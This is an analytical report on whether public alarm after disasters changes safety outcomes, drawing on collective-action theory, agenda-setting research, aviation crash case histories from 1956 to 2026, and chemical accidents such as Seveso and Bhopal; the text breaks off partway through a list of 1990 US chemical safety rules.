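# Does Public Alarm About a Technology Change Its Safety Outcomes?

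## The claim that public concern changes nothing, and how to test it

Public alarm about a technology is widespread fear or anger, visible in polls, news coverage, protests, complaints or changes in what people buy. Aviation, chemical manufacturing and nuclear power have provoked it, usually after an accident. Governments then passed laws, companies spent money on equipment and training, and in some cases accidents became rarer. Political scientists and economists disagree about how much the alarm contributed to these changes.

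The claim is hard to test partly because laws are easier to observe than their effects. A safety outcome is a measured change in accidents, deaths, injuries or a close precursor of them, such as near-collisions between aircraft. A new statute or a company's promise may or may not lead to such a change.

Fatalists claim that worrying about a dangerous technology changes nothing, which can mean three different things. The individual version is that one person's concern makes no difference. The political version is that even the whole public's concern does not change rules or spending. The technical version is that public alarm does lead to new rules and spending, but these don't make the technology any safer. Evidence against one version may not refute the others. For example, a crowd may change a rule that none of its members could change alone, and a legislature could pass a law after every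 scare without saving any lives.

### One person's concern

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case for the individual version in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), where he disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to advance it. Safety is this kind of interest, because a better-built airliner protects every passenger, including those who never complained about the old one. Anyone who works for the improvement spends their own time and money but gets only a small share of the benefit.

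Olson gave three cumulative reasons why large groups fail in this situation. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, any one member or handful of members is less likely to gain enough to justify providing the benefit without the others, and organising becomes harder. He called such groups "latent" because their power stays unused unless individuals face a separate reward for contributing or punishment for not contributing. He argued that large national labour unions survived mostly because membership was compulsory.

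Olson's argument is strong because, he says, it applies even to generous people. A farmer who put other farmers' interests above his own would still have no reason to cut his crop to raise the price for them, since none of them would notice the difference. Olson compared him to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* presents the same reasoning as a dilemma: if the supply of a shared good is inadequate, one person's contribution will not make it adequate, and if the supply is adequate, that person can enjoy it without contributing.

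Olson admitted that taking a pail of water from a river does lower it. He concluded that a contribution too small to notice is pointless, but that looks doubtful if its tiny effect reaches millions of people, or if one more complaint has a small chance of changing a decision. Whether the contribution is worth making depends on numbers that Olson did not supply. His theory also concerns contributions that cost something, such as union dues or a striker's lost wages, whereas fear after a plane crash arises without anyone organising it. Olson can explain why most frightened people never write to their representative, but he did not show that the letters of those who do write have no effect.

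### The whole public's concern

Olson's reasoning also supports the political version. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Gilens and Page point out that officials who know that scattered citizens seldom organise may feel free to ignore them, and then offer statistical evidence that officials do ignore them. Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 proposed changes to US federal policy that national surveys had asked people about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each change, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile of income (a stand-in for the economic elite), and counted the powerful interest groups on either side.

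Taken alone, the median citizen's support for a policy change predicts its adoption reasonably well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also includes affluent citizens and interest groups, that coefficient drops to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient is 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two influences held at neutral, the chance of adoption stays near 30 per cent whether few or most average citizens want the change. When support among the affluent rises from one in five to four in five, the chance of adoption rises from about 18 to about 45 per cent. Even changes that 80 per cent of the public wanted were adopted only 43 per cent of the time.

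These numbers do not establish the political version of the fatalist's claim, though they strongly favor it. Median and affluent opinion correlate at 0.78 across these issues, so the two groups often want the same thing, and Gilens and Page stress that ordinary citizens often get what they want. If a plane crash frightened passengers of every income, the resulting rule would count in this model as affluent influence, even though public alarm had produced it.

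The survey questions also measured opinion but not salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about. Alarm is a surge in salience, and salience can fall while opinion holds steady. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of a decade of American polling, found that support for environmental protection lasted even though pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named unprompted. The proposals that Gilens and Page studied were prominent enough for a pollster to ask about, but their model doesn't separate issues people had a view on from issues that had led the news for a month. They mention an older suggestion by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people are watching. After a famous disaster, the conflict is broad and many people are watching.

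### Whether rules make a technology safer

Writers who describe technology as driving itself come nearest to the technical version. According to the book chapter *The Technological System*, the French thinker Jacques Ellul held that "technique", his word for the whole body of efficient methods, had become autonomous and often ran independently of human will. The essay *Reframing Technocracy* quotes a 1977 passage in which Langdon Winner, a political theorist who was critical of Ellul, asked whether certain technical requirements govern an advanced society regardless of who holds power.

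Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply the idea to artificial intelligence. They wrote for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that inventions arrive when their prerequisites do, and that different people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, separately found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. They also argue that attempts to hold back a uniquely useful technology fail, as US controls on encryption did in the 1990s. In their view, nuclear power was easy to restrict only because coal, oil and gas could do the same job.

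Critics replied that this leaves out human choice. Kulveit objected in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity coordinates badly now but could learn to do it better, and Drago argued in *Technocalvinism* (2025) that people can still influence which technologies come first. A concession by Barnett and colleagues matters more to the question of safety than either reply: they allow that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. Their thesis is about whether a technology arrives at all. Even if the jet engine was inevitable, as they suggest, it doesn't follow that the rate of jet crashes was.

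Researchers who study disasters have a better argument for the technical version. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) warn in *During Disaster* that a new law passed after an event is not evidence that anyone learned from it. Many such laws give existing agencies and programmes more money without examining whether the existing policy worked. A company could fully comply with such a law and keep having the same accidents.

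### From accident to fewer accidents

For alarm to improve safety, an accident must alarm the public, the alarm must draw officials' attention, that attention must lead to a rule or a company's investment, and the rule or investment must reduce accidents. The political version of the claim is that alarm doesn't lead to rules, and the technical version is that rules don't reduce accidents. People who hold the individual version accept every step and deny only that any one person contributes. A chain this long can fail often even if every step is fairly reliable. If alarm drew official attention half the time, attention produced a rule half the time, and rules worked half the time, one scare in eight would lead to fewer accidents.

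Political scientists have studied the middle of the chain most closely. John Kingdon argued in 1984 that three streams run through government independently, an account that Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) still uses. The streams are problems competing for notice, policies that their backers offer as solutions, and politics, meaning who holds office and what mood they think the country is in. A window for change opens when the streams join. Problems often need a push before that happens, which Kingdon called a focusing event. He used the term loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience.

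Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) made the idea precise enough to measure. It defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, that does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, that concentrates the harm on a particular place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn of at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can know beforehand which events will have any effect.

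Many alarming events have little effect on policy. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States draw attention but do not often change policy, and that single events tend not to create an opportunity for change unless experience of the problem has been building up. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did break a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, while the reactor accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results. An industry can also use these events. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often respond to them by trying to widen the issue or contain it.

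Windows close fast, and the economist Anthony Downs had an explanation. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts worry about it, but the public does not.
2. A dramatic event brings alarm, along with euphoric confidence that somebody can fix the problem quickly.
3. People realise what a fix would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
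4. Interest declines as people grow discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer problem usually takes over.
5. The issue passes into a long twilight with occasional revivals.

Downs wrote that the agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm almost always persist, and often have some effect after public attention has moved on. Only the earlier stages of his theory seem to support the claim that public concern changes nothing.

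Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked this claim against 2,071 events in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Activity in a policy area peaked when public concern was greatest or just after. In the five areas where they could compare the decades before and after a peak, activity averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards. Some of that rise may reflect general growth in the federal government's work. The findings are still fair evidence that public concern has a lasting effect on government, but organisational changes do not show that safety improved.

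### Three rival explanations

Suppose that accidents do fall after a scare. At least three other explanations would produce the same sequence with the alarm doing no work.

An accident produces technical information as well as news coverage. Investigators find a cracked part, engineers redesign it, and later machines are safer. All of this could happen even if no newspaper reported the accident.

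Firms also act to protect their profits. An explosion destroys an expensive plant, raises insurance premiums and stops production, which is reason enough to prevent another. But when fear changes what customers buy, that is itself a form of public alarm. If an airline improves its maintenance because frightened customers have stopped booking, alarm has worked without government action. Only losses that a firm would have suffered even with a calm public count towards this rival explanation.

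The accident rate may have already been falling before the public became alarmed, as old equipment was retired and operators gained experience. Downs thought social problems were usually far worse before the public noticed them than by the time it did.

A simple comparison can be badly wrong when the rate is already falling, as an invented example shows. A country's ferries make the same number of crossings every year. Year 5 is a bad year and ends with a fire that kills hundreds of people. The public is furious, and parliament passes a safety law that takes effect at the start of year 6.

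| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | 92 | 84 | 76 | 90 | 60 | 52 | 44 | 36 |

The figures provide no evidence that the law had any effect. Accidents were already falling by 8 a year before the fire, and continuing that trend gives 60, 52, 44 and 36 for years 6 to 9, exactly the numbers in the table. The transport minister could still truthfully report that accidents fell by 45 per cent, from an average of 88 a year over years 1 to 4 to 48 a year over years 6 to 9. The minister could also report a fall of a third from year 5 to year 6, but year 5 was 22 above the trend because of bad luck. Luck that bad seldom repeats, so year 6 was likely to be better whatever parliament did, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

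Extending the earlier trend is a guess. The easy repairs may have run out by year 5, and accidents might have levelled off without the law, in which case the law deserves considerable credit. Difference-in-differences can help by comparing the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose accidents in a neighbouring country that had no fire and passed no law fell from an average of 80 to an average of 40 over the same years. That matches the first country's drop of 40, leaving no extra decline to attribute to the law. If the neighbour's accidents fell only from 80 to 65, then 25 of the 40 remain to be explained, provided that accidents would otherwise have fallen by the same amount in both countries. Those 25 reflect the combined effect of the fire and everything that came after it, including whatever engineers learned from the wreck, so the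 comparison can't show how many of them came from the public's anger.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Case histories are the best way to see how each step leads to the next. Hearings, memos and votes can show that a legislator who had blocked a bill for years changed sides in the week after a disaster and gave the disaster as the reason. But case histories are a poor guide to how often this happens, because historians tend to pick disasters that led to change. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, say they selected cases in which regulatory change typically did follow a crisis. They add that the belief that crises spur regulation is so widespread that hardly anyone has tested it. They also name exceptions in both directions. Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps changed little, and the US acid rain programme of 1990 came without a preceding crisis.

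Accident statistics measure safety outcomes, which case histories often leave out. Only counts of crashes, leaks and deaths can refute the technical version of the claim. But researchers cannot tell from a falling count alone what caused the fall, as the ferry example shows. Disasters such as reactor meltdowns are so rare that researchers may wait decades for a meaningful count, so they study precursors such as equipment failures instead.

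To separate the effects of alarm from those of the accident that caused it, researchers need a natural experiment, a study that uses a chance difference in circumstances in place of random assignment. For example, two similar chemical leaks might happen, one on a quiet news day and the other on the day of a royal wedding. Engineers can learn the same lessons from both, and the direct losses are alike, so if safety later improves more at plants like the one that leaked on the quiet day, publicity is the likely reason. Such coincidences are uncommon. They also tend to change the amount of coverage only modestly, so their effects may be a weak guide to those of a national panic.

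Field experiments give researchers the most control but cover the shortest part of the chain from public concern to safety outcomes. Researchers can randomly choose which officials receive a letter or which companies receive a complaint, then compare how recipients and non-recipients act. This directly tests the individual version of the claim, because random selection rules out the possibility that the recipients were about to act anyway. However, researchers cannot randomly assign disasters, and these experiments usually measure a reply, a vote or an inspection, which is several steps away from preventing an accident.

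## Air crashes: new laws, new equipment and accident rates

Airline crashes are among the best-documented accidents in the world, because governments investigate almost all of them and US accident counts go back to the 1950s. The five cases below run from 1956 to late 2026. In four of them, someone had proposed an important part of the remedy years before the crash, but it had not been adopted. This weakens the rival explanation that accidents make flying safer simply by teaching engineers something new, because where officials already knew the remedy, the crash must have contributed something else.

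### The Grand Canyon collision, 1956

A TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart on the morning of 30 June 1956 and collided over the Grand Canyon an hour and a half later. All 128 people aboard the two planes died in what was then the worst US airline accident. According to *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, an accident history by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, both crews had left the controlled airways to fly more direct routes. Outside those airways, pilots avoided each other by looking out of the window. About 18 minutes before the collision, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports from both flights that they were at the same altitude and expected to cross the same line on the map at the same time. He did not warn either crew, and no rule required him to.

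The danger was well known before the crash. In the late 1940s Congress accepted a plan to modernise air traffic control, but the responsible agency's budget then fell while civil and military officials argued over navigation systems. In 1955 the Harding Report, a government study, warned that the need for better traffic management had become critical. A House panel began hearings on the subject shortly before the crash, according to the agency's chronology (FAA, 2022). Collisions were fairly common, with 127 in the United States between 1948 and 1955 according to Time, but they killed only 226 people in all, which may be why Congress felt little pressure.

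After the crash, the public learned how little airspace was under air traffic control, which officials testified about at hearings in Las Vegas a week later. The Los Angeles Times' *Crash Set a New Course* (2006) describes a shocked country and editorial cartoons that showed newly signed highway bills beside cobwebbed airway plans. Congress reversed the budget cuts and paid for long-range radar. HistoryNet puts the spending at nearly $250 million and the Los Angeles Times at $810 million, perhaps because they count different years or programmes.

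Creating a new agency took longer. According to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, civil and military aircraft collided twice more in the spring of 1958, and President Eisenhower asked Congress for swift action in June. Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act that summer, creating the Federal Aviation Agency, which later became the Federal Aviation Administration.

This case counts heavily against the political version of fatalism because investigators learned so little from the crash. They concluded that the pilots had not seen each other, could not establish why, and made no recommendations. Congress then paid for radar and a joint civil-military system, which had both been proposed earlier but had lacked money. Still, Congress might have acted a few years later anyway, because Eisenhower had appointed an adviser to plan a new system some months before the crash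 and jet airliners were about to enter service. The equipment also arrived slowly. Aircraft above 18,000 feet did not all have to carry a transponder that identified them to radar until 1971.

### ValuJet and TWA, 1996

On 11 May 1996, a fire broke out in the cargo hold of ValuJet flight 592, where a contractor's badly packed oxygen generators had ignited. The plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. On 17 July, TWA flight 800 exploded off New York, killing 230. The book chapter *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* cites a CBS News poll taken days later, in which 83 per cent of regular fliers wanted airlines and government to spend more on safety even if tickets cost more. Politicians could meet this demand at little expense to the government, since airlines and their customers would pay.

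After a cargo fire on an airliner in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not impose them, urged the FAA to require fire detectors and extinguishing systems in cargo holds like ValuJet's. The FAA declined because it thought the cost was too high. It required the equipment in 1998, after 110 people had died in the ValuJet crash, although the engineering case had barely changed in those ten years. Airlines had until 2001 to install it.

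The FAA once had a duty to promote the airline industry as well as regulate it, and critics had long complained that the two duties conflicted. Congress removed the duty to promote in October 1996. The amendment changed only a few words of the statute, and it is hard to identify an inspection that turned out differently because of it.

The alarm over TWA 800 was partly about the wrong danger. Many people assumed that a bomb had destroyed the plane, and President Clinton quickly set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore that spent much of its effort on airport security. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank. The FAA did not require airlines to make fuel tanks less flammable until 2008, when probably few passengers were still worried about the danger. This fits well with Anthony Downs's observation that programmes outlast the attention that created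 them, but also with the more pessimistic view that public fear did little to make fuel tanks safer sooner.

The Gore Commission's report of February 1997 set a national target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years. The target was unusual because it applied to accidents themselves and anyone could later check whether it had been met.

### Colgan Air, 2009

Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled and fell on a house near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. Relatives of the dead made dozens of trips to Washington to lobby for stricter pilot standards, and Congress passed a law in the summer of 2010.

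Mancur Olson's theory does not fully explain why these families gave up months of their own time for a benefit that every passenger would share. Their small number made it easier to organise, as Olson would have expected, but grief seems to have motivated them when self-interest would not have.

Part of the law revived tighter limits on pilots' working hours, which the FAA had drafted in 1995 but never finished. The FAA issued new limits in 2011 but left out cargo pilots. The families' best-known achievement was a rule that raised the flying experience required of airline co-pilots from 250 hours to 1,500, with some exceptions. Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours on the night of the crash, so critics doubt that the rule addresses what went wrong. Supporters answer that the captain had far fewer when Colgan hired him.

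### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Three weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law that encouraged the FAA to hand more certification work to manufacturers.

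Within weeks of the Lion Air crash, investigators suspected the Boeing 737 MAX's software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. After the Ethiopian crash, China, the European Union and others grounded it within two days, and the FAA did so on the third. Two similar crashes are better evidence of a fault than one, which explains some of the difference in how regulators responded. But much of the information was already available after the first crash, and the second caused a far greater outcry.

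In December 2020 Congress passed an aircraft certification law that relatives of the Ethiopian victims had lobbied for. It requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like the one that failed, and gives the FAA more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. The law wasn't needed to fix the MAX, because the FAA had already made Boeing redesign the software before letting the aircraft fly again in November 2020. It was meant to prevent future mistakes, and nobody has measured whether it has. In 2022, at Boeing's request, Congress softened the law by waiving a deadline for improved cockpit alerts that would have delayed two new versions of the MAX, though it required Boeing to make other safety changes in return.

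### The Washington collision, 2025

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines jet collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Aircraft near busy airports must broadcast their position with a system called ADS-B Out, but the military had an exemption and the helicopter was not transmitting. A companion system, ADS-B In, shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The NTSB had recommended it for more than a decade, but no rule required it. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, has said the pilots would have avoided the collision if both aircraft had carried it, according to the Little Apple Post's *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026).

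The FAA closed the stretch of helicopter route near the airport within weeks. Congress has taken much longer:

- **December 2025:** The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In.
- **February 2026:** The House rejected it under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. The Pentagon had raised last-minute concerns, as Reuters' *Lawmakers, air collision victim families urge US House to pass aviation safety* (2026) describes. The vote was 264 to 133, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Vows to Keep Fighting for Aviation Safety*, which is one vote short.
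- **March 2026:** House committees approved a rival bill, the ALERT Act. They had amended it after Homendy complained that it did not require ADS-B In universally, as the trade publication AIN (2026) reported.
- **April 2026:** The House passed the ALERT Act by 396 to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.
- **7 December 2026:** Leaders from both chambers announced a compromise, again called the ROTOR Act. Blair (2026), in *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash*, gives 2031 as the deadline for ADS-B In.

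The compromise would also narrow the military's exemption and order safety reviews of helicopter routes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The leaders announced it before either chamber had voted on the final text. They expected to attach it to a year-end package, probably the government funding bill, which was likely to come to a vote that week.

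More than 22 months after the crash, there was still no law, and the equipment deadline was about five years away. The victims' families had lobbied throughout, and members of both parties thanked them for it. Politicians would have thanked them in any case, but it is hard to see who else, apart from the NTSB, would have kept pressing Congress after the February defeat. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, reported in July that the NTSB was doing so, but the agency had been recommending ADS-B In for years with little result.

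### Did accidents become rarer?

Air crashes became rarer after the new laws and equipment, but they had already been getting rarer for a long time. In *Fear of Flying?*, a review of the research, the economist Nancy Rose (1991) charted accidents per million departures at large US airlines from 1955 to 1990. The rates of total and fatal accidents both fell substantially, though they varied a lot from year to year. American Airlines, for example, had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60, 7.7 in 1966–70 and 3.8 in the early to mid-1980s.

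Accident rates had therefore been falling for about 40 years when Congress acted in 1996, 55 years when it acted in 2010 and 65 years when it acted in 2020. The decline was also steady. Rose fitted a trend to the years up to 1977, and it closely predicted the accident rates of the 1980s, even though the government had stopped controlling fares and routes in between. The record is not much help for the 1958 law, because three years of earlier data can't establish a trend.

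Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight, worldwide, fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk roughly halved every decade, including in many countries that passed none of these laws. Those countries provide only a rough comparison, because most of them fly American or European aircraft and copy many American rules.

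The evidence is mixed on whether the FAA's 1978 rules for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, made them safer. The rules set stricter requirements for pilots, training and maintenance. Deaths per passenger fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, an apparent effect that Rose called dramatic. But over nearly the same years, the risk on large US jets, which the new rules did not cover, fell by about two-thirds, from 1 death in 2.5 million flights to 1 in 7.4 million, so a difference-in-differences comparison shows no clear benefit from the rules. The best evidence in their favour is that most of the decline on commuter airlines came in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the rules addressed.

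The Gore Commission's target had better results. A joint team of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions adopted it and reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Had the risk followed the worldwide trend, it would have fallen by about half. Some of the extra decline was probably regression to the mean, because the mid-1990s were unusually deadly for US airlines.

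Crash counts since then also suggest that safety improved faster than the old trend. Leaving out the hijackings of September 2001, US passenger airlines had seven crashes that killed ten or more people between 2000 and 2009, and none between 2010 and 2024. If the rate had kept halving every decade, one would expect four or five in the later period. The law that followed the Colgan crash can't explain all of the improvement, because its main rules for pilots took effect only in 2013 and 2014, after the airlines had already gone four years without such a crash. The programmes that grew out of the 1996 alarm were running throughout, and airlines also had newer aircraft, better simulators and cockpit warnings about nearby terrain.

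### What airlines learn from

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined accidents and lesser incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. It tested whether an airline's record over the previous three years predicted its later record, allowing for its size, age and profits. Airlines with more past accidents and incidents had slightly lower rates afterwards. One extra event in the previous year went with a fall of about 0.04 events per 100,000 departures, against an average of about 4.

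The variety of causes mattered much more. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in the variety of causes across an airline's past events was associated with a drop of about 1.7 events per 100,000 departures. Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes force managers to look beyond the pilot for deeper ones. An executive told them about two accidents in one year at the same airline. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing, and in the other, mechanics had forgotten to replace covers on the engines. A company culture that prized leaving on time had led to both accidents.

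Across all airlines, Haunschild and Sullivan found that more severe past events predicted more trouble later. If fear drove improvement, we would expect the opposite, because the worst accidents frighten people most. Among airlines with fairly uniform fleets, however, severe events were followed by less trouble. I wouldn't put much weight on these results, because severe accidents may simply be a sign of a badly run airline.

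At large airlines with mixed fleets, accident rates instead fell as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan say this could reflect better technology, lessons from other airlines' accidents or pressure from the FAA. Any effect of reforms won by public alarm would be mixed in with these.

Near misses allow a sharper test, because an accident and a near miss can contain the same technical lesson and differ only in luck. In 2000, Southwest flight 1455 ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach of a kind that had previously ended safely. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* recounts that investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. If information were all that mattered, airlines would learn from both kinds of event.

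In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) followed US airlines from 1990 to 2007 (64 airlines, according to Newswise). Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious, as with a fire on board or ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They did not improve after events that looked harmless, such as a crew member falling ill, faulty cockpit displays and false alarms, according to The Enterprise.

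This suggests that airlines need fear as well as information to improve safety. It is less clear that the public must be afraid too. Airlines learn from small fires that crews put out, which few passengers hear about, so managers' own fear of a familiar danger seems to be enough. Accidents also get a full federal investigation while most near misses do not, so airlines rarely have equal information about the two. Public alarm probably matters most for dangers that insiders have stopped noticing. After the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, the NTSB examined records from a little over three years and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about a nautical mile of each other and 400 feet in height. The FAA had the data but left the helicopter route open until after the collision, which killed 67 people.

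### Passengers and investors

Rose suggested, without testing the idea, that the nation's preoccupation with air safety might ultimately explain the high standards of US airlines. This could happen through the market, for example, if frightened passengers avoid an airline or a type of aircraft and investors expect them to.

Passengers do not avoid an aircraft type for long after a crash. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, researchers compared 18 routes in the six months before and after and found no systematic move away from the aircraft. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three travellers who would otherwise have chosen a DC-10 avoided it when booking in the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10 per cent of their earlier level.

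Airlines lose a little more. In a study of fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985 that Rose reviewed, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 per cent on the first trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 prices. Before deregulation, accidents had virtually no effect on bookings. After deregulation, an airline that had an accident lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, but that estimate rests on 13 accidents and is barely distinguishable from chance. Another study found that shares fell 2.3 per cent over two days after crashes caused by pilot error. It attributed between a third and a half of the loss to higher insurance premiums, which public alarm does not cause.

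Manufacturers' large losses after a crash tend to come when a regulator steps in. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, lost about 10 per cent of its market value in the four days after the Chicago crash, and its shares fell by another 10 per cent when the FAA grounded the aircraft. After the Sioux City crash, when the FAA grounded no aircraft, its shares moved with the market. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. After the ValuJet crash, shares in low-cost airlines fell heavily while those of the major airlines rose slightly, according to *Plane Crashes and Public Policy*.

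Punishing an airline could even make it less safe. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. It found that a rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin was associated with a fall of about 7 per cent in its expected accident rate the following year. The pattern held when she compared each airline with itself over time, so it does not just reflect well-managed airlines being both safer and more profitable. It was strongest among the smaller airlines and absent or nearly absent among the largest.

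A boycott probably adds little danger. Losing 15 per cent of one month's traffic costs an airline a little over 1 per cent of its yearly revenue, and even if all of that came out of profit, Rose's average estimate implies an accident rate only about 1 per cent higher. The increase might be two or three times as large for a small airline. Passengers who respond to a crash by driving instead of flying, as some did after September 2001, take on a much larger risk.

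## Chemical disasters: disclosure laws, industry codes and accident rates

Chemical accidents are harder to study than air crashes because for a long time no government counted them consistently. European records begin in 1984, after Europe adopted its main safety law, and US records of accidents at the most hazardous plants begin in the 1990s. Chemical disasters led to safety rules, an investigation board, a law that made plants publish their emissions and a code that the industry wrote for itself. Economists have tested the emissions law and the industry code with data from thousands of plants.

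### Seveso, 1976

On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, a town north of Milan, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a very toxic by-product. The company took more than a week to confirm to the authorities that the cloud contained dioxin, and the first residents left their homes two weeks after the release. Nobody died at the time. About 200 people, mostly children, developed a disfiguring skin disease, and officials had tens of thousands of animals slaughtered to keep dioxin out of food.

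In June 1982 the European Community adopted what became known as the Seveso Directive. It required companies that handled dangerous substances to work out what could go wrong and take precautions. Those with the largest quantities also had to submit a safety report to the authorities and help them plan for emergencies. People living nearby had a right to know what to do in an accident, and governments had to report major accidents to the European Commission. Several of these duties addressed what had gone wrong at Seveso, where neither the residents nor the mayor knew what was in the cloud.

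Seveso was only one cause of the directive. British officials had been working on similar rules since an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. Flixborough was much deadlier, but the directive was named after Seveso, where invisible dioxin had settled on gardens and playgrounds. The directive took six years to pass, which suggests that officials kept working on it long after most Europeans had stopped thinking about dioxin. They tightened it in 1987 and 1988, after the Bhopal disaster and a warehouse fire near Basel that poisoned the Rhine.

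### Bhopal and Institute, 1984 and 1985

On the night of 2 December 1984, a tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate over the city. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, reports more than 2,500 deaths and 200,000 injuries, and later estimates of the deaths are several times higher. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had been warning in print since 1982 that the plant could destroy the city, but neither the company nor the state government acted on his articles.

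According to Wolf, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determined in 1985 that more than 6,900 toxic releases had killed 135 Americans and injured nearly 1,500 in the previous five years. The United States had no comprehensive national programme to inform people which chemicals nearby plants held or to require planning for leaks. Some states and cities already had such laws, which workers and local campaigners had fought for.

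Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 that plant leaked a cloud of other pesticide ingredients, injuring six workers and sending more than a hundred residents to hospital, according to EPA's *TRI Program Milestones* (2015). Managers had not alerted local officials because they did not believe the gas would leave the site. Nobody died, but the leak made it much harder to argue that a disaster like Bhopal could happen only in a poor country.

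Public demand for information about chemical releases "skyrocketed" after Bhopal, according to EPA's *25 Years of EPCRA*. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) in October 1986, although the chemical industry and the Reagan administration's EPA strongly opposed its disclosure provisions. Plants that held listed chemicals had to tell state and local officials about them and immediately report any sizeable leak, and local committees had to write emergency plans. Manufacturers also had to publish their routine emissions every year.

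Bhopal probably contributed pressure more than ideas, since states had already passed right-to-know laws. The timing also helped, because Congress was already renewing the Superfund law on toxic waste sites and attached the new act to that bill. Reagan considered a veto because he disliked the bill's taxes, but gave way to strong public support for the clean-up programme. The earlier scare over waste buried at Love Canal in New York State therefore also contributed to the act's passage.

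The emergency planning was much weaker in practice than on paper. Congress gave local committees no money to write their plans, and at least 32 states gave them none either. About 40 per cent of the 3,808 committees missed the 1988 deadline.

### The rules of 1990

Congress turned from planning for accidents to preventing them in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. A year earlier, an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers. The amendments required three things:

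- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, had to issue a process-safety standard. It did so in 1992, and plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals must now analyse their hazards, maintain critical equipment, train their operators and investigate near misses.
- The EPA had to write a similar rule to protect the public outside the fence. Its Risk Management Program dates from 1996, and plants had until 1999 to comply. They must also estimate how far their worst possible release would spread.
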